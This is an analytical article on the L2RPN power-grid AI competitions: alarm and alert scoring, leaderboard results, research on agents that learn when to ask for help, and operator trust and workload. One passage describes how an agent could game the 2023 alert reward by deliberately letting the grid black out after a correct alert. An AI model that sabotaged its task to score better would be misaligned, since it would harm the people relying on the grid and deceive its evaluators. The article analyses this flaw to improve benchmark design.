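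A simpler solution is to keep the controller the same and change only the alarm module. The organisers did this when they tried both alarm modules on each of two controllers. Lehna and colleagues also tested their five prediction models on the same recorded runs. The models' accuracy at telling safe states from approaching failures ranged from 82% to 87%, so the choice of model made only a modest difference.

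Grid2Op is well suited to such tests because an alarm doesn't affect the grid. Researchers could record a controller's runs once and replay them with any number of alarm modules, each with the same attention budget. They would also need to record any internal results that a module uses, such as Xd_silly's failed searches. Replaying the runs would rule out deliberate failure, because a module can't change a recorded run.

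The organisers did not publish a test of their simple overload rule on the top agents' runs. For Xd_silly, that test would show how many of its five valid alarms came from detecting an overloaded line and how many depended on its search for a remedy. If the overload rule warned of the same five blackouts without raising more alarms than the agent did, the search would have added nothing to the agent's ability to predict its own failures.

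## How did the 2023 competition change the test?

In 2023, agents had to name the power lines whose loss they could not handle, rather than predict when they would fail. These warnings, called alerts, counted toward the score only when the simulated opponent attacked a line, so an agent could do well without guessing when the next attack would come.

RTE ran this edition with the Île-de-France region around Paris. Jumelages-Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023) describes the prize as a regional grant of up to €500,000 for the winner's research project with RTE. The competition used the full IEEE 118-bus grid instead of the one-third version from 2021. The full grid had 118 substations and 186 lines, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, one of the competitors.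 Agents could also use storage and act separately in three zones. RTE (2023) described their task as managing overloads, avoiding blackouts and sending alerts "when closer supervision is needed".

The 2022 edition apparently had no warnings. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* describes that edition's new energy mix and penalty for fossil fuels but mentions no alarm, and Artelys calls the 2023 score for warnings a new feature.

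### A warning for each line

An alert means that the agent may not keep the grid running for the next hour if it loses a particular line. `AlertReward`, a public class in Grid2Op that teams could use for training, tests alerts as follows:

1. The agent submits its alerts together with its grid action, before it can see whether the opponent will attack in that step.
2. If the opponent disconnects a line, the class checks whether the agent named that line in the same step. An earlier alert that the agent did not repeat doesn't count, and neither does one raised after the attack.
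3. If a blackout follows within 12 steps, or one hour, the agent has failed to withstand the attack. Otherwise it has survived.

Artelys describes the alert a little differently, as a warning about a line loss in the next hour. In `AlertReward`, the hour starts with the attack, so an agent that rates a line as critical all afternoon has to repeat its alert every five minutes. The alerts therefore work more like a constantly updated list of dangerous lines than a series of alarms.

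The 2023 competition seems to have dropped the attention budget. Neither `AlertReward` nor the official 2023 scoring code refers to it. The alert data that Grid2Op added to agents' observations show how long an alert has lasted and how many the agent has raised, but not a remaining budget. The simulator still contains the budget code, presumably because the 2021 environment needs it.

Grid2Op (2023) includes an example agent that raises alerts by a fixed rule. At every step, it simulates the loss of each line that the opponent could attack. It ranks the lines by how many overloads their loss would cause, then by the load on the worst-affected line. It raises alerts for the top 30%, leaving out any line whose loss would leave every other line below 99% of its limit.

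Like the organisers' look-ahead rule for alarms, this ignores the moves the agent would make in response, so a capable agent using it would raise many needless alerts. The 30% cap can also suppress correct alerts if more than 30% of the lines are dangerous at once.

A team could do better by simulating its own agent's response to each loss. The 2023 Grid2Op environment made this easier by providing forecasts 12 steps ahead, which was as long as the agent had to survive.

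### When an alert pays

By default, `AlertReward` gives these points for each attack:

| | Blackout within an hour | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for the attacked line | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the grid will black out within an hour if the opponent attacks the line. The expected points are:

- with an alert: 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1;
- without an alert: −10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 11*p*.

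The alert is the better choice when 3*p* − 1 is greater than 1 − 11*p*, or when *p* is above 1/7 (about 14%).

If an agent simulates the loss of a line under many possible forecasts and fails in a quarter of them, it should raise an alert, because the expected score is −0.25 points with an alert and −1.75 without one. If it fails in only a tenth, it should stay silent, because the expected score is −0.7 with an alert and −0.1 without one. The chance of an attack doesn't affect this choice, because an alert for a line that nobody attacks doesn't change the score.

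The low threshold allows many false alerts. If an attacked line's blackout risk were just above it, the grid would survive six in seven attacks, and the agent would still be right to warn every time. `AlertReward` penalizes a missed warning six times as heavily as a needless one. An agent that stays silent before a blackout scores 12 points less than one that alerts, while a false alert scores two points less than silence.

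The competition may not have used these values. The official scorer in Grid2Op (2023) takes its warning score from a separate class, `_AlertTrustScore`, and doesn't list that class's payoffs. It uses only the value at the last step of a scenario, multiplied by 100. `AlertReward` returns 1 at the end of any completed week, so using it unchanged would have given every completed week 100 points regardless of its alerts. `_AlertTrustScore` almost certainly works differently, probably by combining the results of all the attacks in the week. The threshold of one in seven therefore applies to the public training reward, and the threshold for the leaderboard may have been different.

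In the 2023 scorer, running the grid counted for 60%, warnings (the "assistant score") for 25% and the use of renewable energy for 15%. The weight of warnings was down from 30% in 2021, but the minimum warning score also fell, from −200 to −300. If the maximum was still 100, warnings could change a week's total by up to 100 points, compared with 90 in 2021.

### What the alert fixed and what it left open

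The table compares the 2021 alarm with the 2023 alert as `AlertReward` tests it.

| | 2021 alarm | 2023 alert |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A blackout in 15 to 55 minutes | A blackout within an hour if the opponent attacks this line now |
| Location | One or more of three zones | A particular line |
| Cost of a false warning | Part of the attention budget | Two points, but only if the opponent attacks the line |
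| Frequency of tests | Once per scenario | Once per attack |
| Sudden blackout after an attack | Counts against the agent unless it raised an alarm at least 15 minutes before the blackout | Counts against the agent only if it had not named the line |
| Blackout more than an hour after an attack | A late enough alarm earns points | An alert before the attack counts as false |

The largest improvement is in how the test scores attacks that nobody could have foreseen. An agent can now earn points for naming a line whose loss it could never survive, such as the one on the 2022 grid, without predicting when the attack will come. It can still lose points through bad luck. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing after the loss of a line, it should give no warning, and it will then lose ten points in one attack out of ten.

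The alert also produces far more data on how well an agent warns. Each 2021 finalist had only eight blackouts, too few to compare their warning skills. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, an undated account of some later agents, gives results for 208 week-long scenarios from the 2023 dataset. Its best agent failed in 58 of them and ran the grid for about 1,200 days in total. If the opponent attacked once a day, as in 2021, there would be about 1,200 tests of whether the agent was right to warn or stay silent.

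Most alerts would still go untested. If the opponent could attack 20 lines, the example agent in Grid2Op could name six of them at every step, which adds up to about 12,000 alerts a week. With one attack a day, the scoring would check the agent's judgement about seven times. The 2021 budget limited an agent to about 12 alarms a week, so in this respect the new design represents the operator's attention less well than the old one. Alerts in the last hour of the week also don't affect the score, because `AlertReward` never judges an attack if the scenario ends first.

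The one-hour limit creates a new problem with slow failures. In two of the 2021 test weeks, both finalists failed towards the end of an attack. Attacks lasted at least two hours, so these blackouts probably came more than an hour after the attack disconnected the line. Under `AlertReward`, an agent that had correctly warned about that line would lose a point for a false alert, and the blackout would score zero. Blackouts with no recent attack, such as one caused by an evening rise in demand, also score zero. In both cases, the 2021 rules penalised an agent for failing without a valid warning.

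`AlertReward` also sets no minimum notice. An agent can raise its first alert in the same step as the attack and earn full points even if the grid fails immediately, leaving the operator at most five minutes to respond. The 2021 rules required at least 15 minutes' notice.

The new test still mixes skill at warning with skill at running the grid. Suppose two agents each face 100 attacks, spread over many weeks. The first never raises an alert and blacks out after two of the attacks, so it earns 98 − 20 = 78 points. The second blacks out after ten. It warns about eight of those but also raises false alerts for ten of the 90 attacks it survives, so it earns 16 − 20 − 10 + 80 = 66 points. The first agent scores higher even though it has shown no ability to predict its own failures.

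An agent could also still raise its score by failing on purpose. Suppose it has raised an alert for a line, the opponent attacks that line, and the agent finds that it can cope. It loses one point if it survives and gains two if it lets the grid black out. If it survives, it can also gain a point for each later attack and one for finishing the week. With *k* attacks still to come, all of which it would survive without raising an alert, survival is worth −1 + *k* + 1, or *k* points. A blackout therefore scores more if fewer than two attacks remain. The operational score discourages this, but its effect is weakest late in the week.

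### The alerts decided first place

Artelys lists the final scores of the top three teams:

| Place | Total | Operational score | Renewables score | Assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Artelys) | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| 2 | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| 3 | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The totals match the official weights to within 0.01. Artelys was slightly behind the second-placed team at running the grid and well behind on renewables. It lost about 2.2 points on these two combined but gained 3.0 from its alerts. With the other team's assistant score, Artelys would have finished second with 61.92.

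This is stronger evidence than the 2021 leaderboard that warning is a separate skill, because in 2021 the operational and alarm scores ranked the top teams in the same order. Artelys concludes that its agent was better at foreseeing its own failures. That is plausible, but the white paper doesn't explain how the agent chose its alerts. It describes modules for deciding when to act, switching, redispatch and restoring the grid, but none for warnings. It also doesn't report how many blackouts the agent warned about or how many of its alerts were false, so the higher score could reflect better predictions or a threshold better suited to the scoring.

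Survival may still matter a lot, judging by the later agents in *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*. The three versions differed in how they coordinated switching between zones.

| Version | Weeks survived, out of 208 | Assistant score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent zones | 135 | 35.07 |
| Single zone | 149 | 42.94 |
| Zones in sequence | 150 | 44.61 |

The account does not describe any change to the alerts. If all three versions used the same alert rule, the rise of almost ten points came from running the grid better.

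A second track, Sim2Real, tested agents on a more realistic simulator than the one they had trained on. Artelys's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. But this score left out the alerts, so the track didn't test whether an agent could still warn before failing when the grid behaved differently from its training. An operator would need to know whether it could before relying on alerts trained in simulation.

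### Who won?

Artelys says it came first on the private leaderboard, which ranked the agents on the final test scenarios. Lair, Bossavy and colleagues (2024), also from Artelys, repeat this in *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation*, the summary of a conference talk. But *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* names a team called LJN as the 2023 winner and puts Artelys second.

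The survey seems to mix up two competitions. It cites CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023), the page for a separate contest that Delft University of Technology held the same summer. TU Delft lists that contest's top three as BYZ-UCSC, ACT SMART and HybridAgent, so neither LJN nor Artelys won it.

LJN is the AI company La Javaness. Its scores in the Île-de-France competition match those of the third-placed team in Artelys's table, so Artelys appears to be right about the leaderboard. LJN may still have won the competition's main prize. The survey's source for its victory is an article by two LJN team members, Sintes and Dang, who call their agent "winning" in the title. The region's grant was for a research project with RTE, and applicants had to submit a form and meet eligibility rules, so the judges may have considered more than the scores. This is the most likely explanation, but it isn't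 established, because the launch report doesn't explain how the judges would choose.

### Alerts since 2023

RTE lists a package called LearningToAlert among the strategies for Grid2Op that have "already proven to work on some cases". The name suggests an agent that learns when to raise alerts, as the 2021 organisers recommended. The package doesn't seem to have its own paper, and RTE's brief endorsement doesn't show whether it outperforms a fixed rule like the one in Grid2Op's example agent.

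According to *grid2op scenario*, the EU-funded project AI4REALNET uses the 2023 grid as the larger of its power-grid environments and plans a version in which the agent receives altered observations. The project's failure forecaster addresses the same question as an alert, but it also provides uncertainty estimates, which a yes-or-no alert can't.

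## Would a timely alarm let a human prevent the blackout?

The 2021 competition didn't test whether a timely alarm would let a human prevent the blackout, because no human took part. Alarms had no effect on the simulation, and the operator was represented only by a budget that limited how often an agent could raise them. If an agent raised a perfect alarm and the grid then blacked out, the agent earned full marks for predicting its failure, whether or not a person could have saved the grid in the remaining 35 minutes.

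### When handing over is worthwhile

An agent should hand over the grid if its own expected loss is greater than the human's expected loss plus the cost of the human's attention:

*A* > *H* + *c*

*A* is the expected loss if the agent stays in control from the present state of the grid, *H* is the expected loss if the operator takes over, and *c* is the loss caused by interrupting the operator. A failure predictor estimates only *A*.

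Suppose an agent sometimes faces a crowded grid, where some lines are out and the rest have almost no spare capacity. At other times it faces a tangled grid, where it has rearranged so many substations that it struggles to find a good next move. The failure rates in this table are invented.

| | Crowded grid | Tangled grid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fails | 60% | 20% |
| Human fails | 55% | 2% |
| Blackouts prevented by 100 handovers | 5 | 18 |
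| Average gain in alarm score from a perfect alarm | 180 | 60 |

An agent that raises an alarm whenever a blackout is more likely than not would warn about the crowded grid, where the probability is 60%, but not the tangled one, where it is 20%. But the operator can do little for the crowded grid. If interrupting the operator is a tenth as bad as a blackout, only the tangled grid justifies a handover. Better calibration wouldn't change which grid triggers the alarm, because both probabilities are already correct.

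A team trying to raise its alarm score would prioritize the wrong grid here. A perfect alarm adds 300 points to a week's alarm score if a blackout follows and nothing if the agent survives. An alarm about the crowded grid therefore earns three times as many points on average as one about the tangled grid, although the operator would prevent 3.6 times as many blackouts on the tangled grid.

Predicting failure would be a good substitute for this comparison if human operators found every grid state about equally easy. For example, if an operator failed 5% of the time in every state, help would be most useful where the agent was most likely to fail.

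The published failures suggest that a timely alarm would let a human prevent some blackouts but not others. Most of the weeks that no agent finished on the 2020 robustness track looked possible to survive in hindsight, so a person might have rescued some of them. But Baidu's agent survived a December morning attack with moves that might be beyond a human, so an alarm then could have handed the grid to a worse controller.

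Unlike the agents, operators can also cut off some customers to protect the rest. Suppose a cascade would cut off 1,000 megawatts of demand, and the operator stops it by disconnecting 50. The operator has prevented 95% of the loss, but the simulator records a blackout either way. *A* and *H* would have to measure unmet demand to be useful for deciding when to hand over control.

### Agents that learn when to ask

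Research on "learning to defer" starts by comparing the machine with the person. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained classifiers to pass some cases to an outside decision-maker, based partly on how well that decision-maker was likely to do. Such a classifier can keep a difficult case if the decision-maker would do no better.

A grid controller makes a long series of connected decisions, so it also matters when the helper should hand back control. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". An agent called the novice has mastered its training tasks and then faces unfamiliar ones with an expert available. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts.

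Each step by the expert deducts *α* × *R* from the novice's reward, where *R* is the expert's average reward per step and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so *R* is 0.1, and *α* is 0.5. The deduction is then 0.05 points per expert step. A novice that would earn 4 points alone might request 20 steps of help and earn 9, which leaves 8 after the deduction. If it left the whole task to the expert, it would keep only 5. The benchmark combines results for several values of *α* because users differ in how much they value an expert's time.

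Because the expert's actions affect the outcome, YRC-Bench measures whether the help was worth its cost, which the 2021 alarm score could not.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice should ask for help. They tested them in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks, and no method came first in more than three. Asking at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods that asked when the novice had low confidence in its next action clearly outperformed a detector of unfamiliar situations in ten environments. This fits Zhang's finding that unfamiliar conditions predict failure poorly on local distribution grids.

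The researchers also trained coordination policies directly on the test tasks, with the expert present, to see how much better a policy could do. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when they could observe the task itself than when they had only the novice's internal signals. An agent trained only to do a task alone may therefore have little usable information about when it needs help.

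The experts in YRC-Bench are programs, so they don't get tired or distracted. Programs could still give a first estimate of whether a blackout can be prevented after an alarm. For example, when SupremaciaChina was heading for a blackout on the third evening of jan28_1, researchers could have given its grid to Xd_silly and continued the simulation. If Xd_silly had prevented the blackout, that would show the grid could still be saved at the time of the alarm, but not that a person could have saved it.

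Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents whose mistakes can be irreparable. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities.

Small risks add up over many steps. An agent with a 0.01% risk of failure at each of the 2,016 steps in a week has an 82% chance of completing the week without failing. A mentor with a tenth of that risk has a 98% chance. The difference, about 16 percentage points, is the agent's "regret".

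Regret depends on how much better the mentor would have done, so an agent isn't penalised for a catastrophe that the mentor would also have caused. The competition penalised every blackout without a valid alarm, including any that no operator could have prevented.

Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They prove that, even with this assumption, an agent in the worst case must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, though the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, their algorithm's regret and rate of questions both approach zero over time.

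The assumption about similar situations may be hard to satisfy on a power grid. A switching move that leaves a line at 99% of its limit may be safe, while the same move on a slightly busier day leaves the line at 101% and starts a cascade.

In both YRC-Bench and the theory, help arrives within the same step. A grid operator needs time to respond.

### Is 35 minutes enough?

Marot and colleagues cite no experiment with operators to support their choice of 35 minutes.

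In that time, the operator would have to understand what the agent has done to the grid, find a remedy, check it and carry it out. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that operators have few automated tools for such decisions and must explore remedies manually, using simulations and their own experience.

The most relevant timing comes from *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). An engineer with control-room experience worked through a series of threatened overloads in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Each trial took about ten minutes, including finding the problem, choosing a remedy and applying it to the simulated grid. At that pace, 35 minutes is generous and even the competition's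 15-minute minimum looks workable. But the study timed only one engineer, who knew that every trial contained a problem and didn't have to take over from an AI controller.

Taking over could be much slower. SupremaciaChina appears to have changed six substations before it failed in jan28_1. At the simulator's limit of one substation per step, an operator would need 30 minutes to restore all six. An alarm 35 minutes ahead would leave five minutes to work out that restoring them was the right response.

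The best warning time also depends on the operator's tools. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud in two sessions at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. As real time approached, the operators were less uncertain about the problem but under more time pressure. The researchers then designed an assistant for sudden outages that lets the operator pick a region and have an AI search it for remedies in under five minutes. With a tool like that, an alarm 20 minutes ahead might be more useful than one 35 minutes ahead, because the agent could be more certain of the later alarm.

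More notice doesn't help if the operator doesn't believe the alarm. An operator could easily trust a reassuring forecast over an alarm that names a zone but gives no reason. Croatian dispatchers trusted such a forecast over their alarms before the European grid split in January 2021.

### How many alarms can an operator handle?

Marot and colleagues also cite no evidence for the attention budget's long-run limit of 1.5 alarms a day, which is far below the alarm rates in industrial guidance.

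The main references on how many alarms an operator can handle are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for the process industries. Under EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and one every five minutes is manageable. ISA-18.2 is similar, with about 150 alarms a day as an acceptable load and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. The competition's budget allows about 1.5 alarms a day, a hundredth of ISA-18.2's acceptable load.

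Counting alarms exaggerates the difference in workload, because an agent's alarm takes more work to handle. A plant alarm usually concerns one measurement, such as the pressure in a tank, and has a prepared response. An alarm from a grid agent means that something may go wrong in a third of the grid and that the agent may have no remedy. At 35 minutes each, 1.5 agent alarms a day would take about 53 minutes to study, while 150 plant alarms at 30 seconds each would take 75 minutes. These handling times are only guesses, but they make the two workloads similar.

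Operators would receive the agent's alarms on top of the ones they already get. In *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, Fallon (2026) reports on simulator training for operators from four American utilities, where alarm management emerged as a difficulty, especially for operators who rotate between stations. Fallon suggests using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file. An agent could similarly attach to each alarm the overloads it expects and the remedies it has already tried. Xd_silly, which raised alarms after a failed search, already had much of this information.

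### Would operators believe the alarms?

Only about 6% of Xd_silly's alarms and 4% of SupremaciaChina's earned points before a blackout. Laboratory research suggests that people could soon start ignoring alarms like these. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to alarms at a rate that roughly matched the share that were genuine. An operator who did the same with Xd_silly's alarms would respond to one in 17, and would have a 73% chance of ignoring all five that earned points.

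Professionals may behave differently. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 warnings of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and no more likely to ignore genuine ones. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, because they were watching the traffic themselves.

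Grid operators have far more at stake than students in an experiment, so they might be more careful. But air traffic controllers' main protection against false alerts was their own view of the situation, which a grid operator would lack if they relied on an agent's alarms so they could do other work. Air traffic control alerts were also genuine about nine times as often as Xd_silly's alarms were valid.

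False alarms would be harder to identify with a human in control. If an operator acts on an alarm and prevents the blackout, the record contains an alarm with no blackout after it, just as it would for a false alarm. Researchers would have to replay the scenario without the operator's intervention to tell the two apart.

### Taking over after a quiet week

Leyli-abadi and colleagues say the 2021 framework keeps operators from drifting out of the loop, but the competition had no operators to test this claim on.

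Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* (1983), which Marot and colleagues cite, that automation leaves people with the hardest problems and takes away the routine practice they need to solve them. Endsley and Kiris tested a related effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) by having participants make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer system, which then failed. Participants who had left the decisions entirely to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide on their own. These effects were smaller with partial automation.

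The alarm rates in the final test suggest that an operator might get little practice. Someone who supervised Xd_silly for 40 hours a week would receive about one alarm a week. About once every 16 working weeks, a blackout would follow an alarm within the scoring window. The rest of the time, the agent would manage without help.

Some needless alarms might be useful because they prompt the operator to look closely at the grid and remember how the agent has arranged it. The attention budget, however, counts every alarm only as a use of the operator's attention. A scheduled check at a quiet time could give the operator the same benefit without reducing trust in the alarms.

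Fallon's training sessions offer a way to measure how much operators have lost track of the grid. During each simulation, the trainer asked them what had changed, what state the system was in and what would happen next, and rated their answers on a five-point scale. Researchers could ask the same questions when an alarm arrives, then compare operators who had been running the grid with those who had left it to an agent.

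### What grid operators have tested

No published study appears to have tested whether grid operators could prevent a blackout when an AI controller warned them that it was about to fail. The existing studies cover assistants that recommend actions while a human stays in charge.

The best evidence comes from *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), an AI4REALNET-funded study of GridOptions, a tool TenneT has deployed in its control room. The tool forecasts overloads up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several possible remedies, with the evidence for and against each.

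The eight senior operators who use the tool each filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Three then completed broader tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload. All scores are out of 100.

| Measure | Operators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |

Four of the eight operators completed every task without help, and none failed a task. These are good results for a tool in real use, but a workload of zero suggests that the test was far from an emergency. Viebahn and colleagues note that a more stressful situation might change the results. The study also included no cases in which the AI recommended a poor solution, so it can't show whether operators would notice one.

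The engineer in Wenskovitch and colleagues' study had a less positive experience with ACAT, a neural network that recommends ways to deal with threatened overloads. The engineer solved the same scenarios with and without ACAT, on different days. The researchers found no significant difference in speed, and the engineer's heart rate suggested slightly more mental effort early in the trials with ACAT. The engineer trusted the operations manual more than ACAT and often disregarded ACAT's recommendations.

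One practical reason was that ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate. Its suggestions also differed from normal operating practice. Unusual moves are part of the reason for using AI on the grid, but an operator who takes over after a series of them may find the grid in a state the manual doesn't cover.

TenneT's operators also contributed to the designs by Koster and colleagues, who proposed a different role for warnings. In their design for planning several hours ahead, the operator and the AI agree on a set of remedies, and the AI then notifies the operator if conditions move outside the plan's limits. Because the operator would already know the plan and have some idea of what to do next, a short warning could be much more useful than an unexplained alarm from an agent that has been working alone.

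The revised version of *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), a paper by RTE's own researchers, recommends building the first complete assistants on the 2021 competition's environment and benchmarking them. AI4REALNET has made some progress towards this. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns, and CORDIS lists procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload among the project's results, but the project's report to September 2025 gives no findings from operators. In February 2026, Bessa planned to combine the assistant's components at RTE that April and make further releases until the project ends in March 2027.

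Other industries have run larger comparisons. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23 in a simulated chemical control room. One group received unfiltered alarms. The others had more support, and the best-supported group had an AI assistant. The study could be this large because most of the volunteers were young people with training in chemical engineering, while a transmission company has far fewer people to recruit.

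A small group could still run a useful test on recorded blackouts. Eight operators could each take over ten grids at the moment of an agent's alarm and face the same later attacks that defeated the agent. If they saved 40 of the 80 grids, researchers could estimate their success rate to within about 11 percentage points, assuming the trials were independent. Varying the notice between 15 and 55 minutes would provide the missing evidence for the 35-minute rule. Some trials should begin at alarms after which the agent survived, to measure how often an unnecessary takeover causes a blackout.
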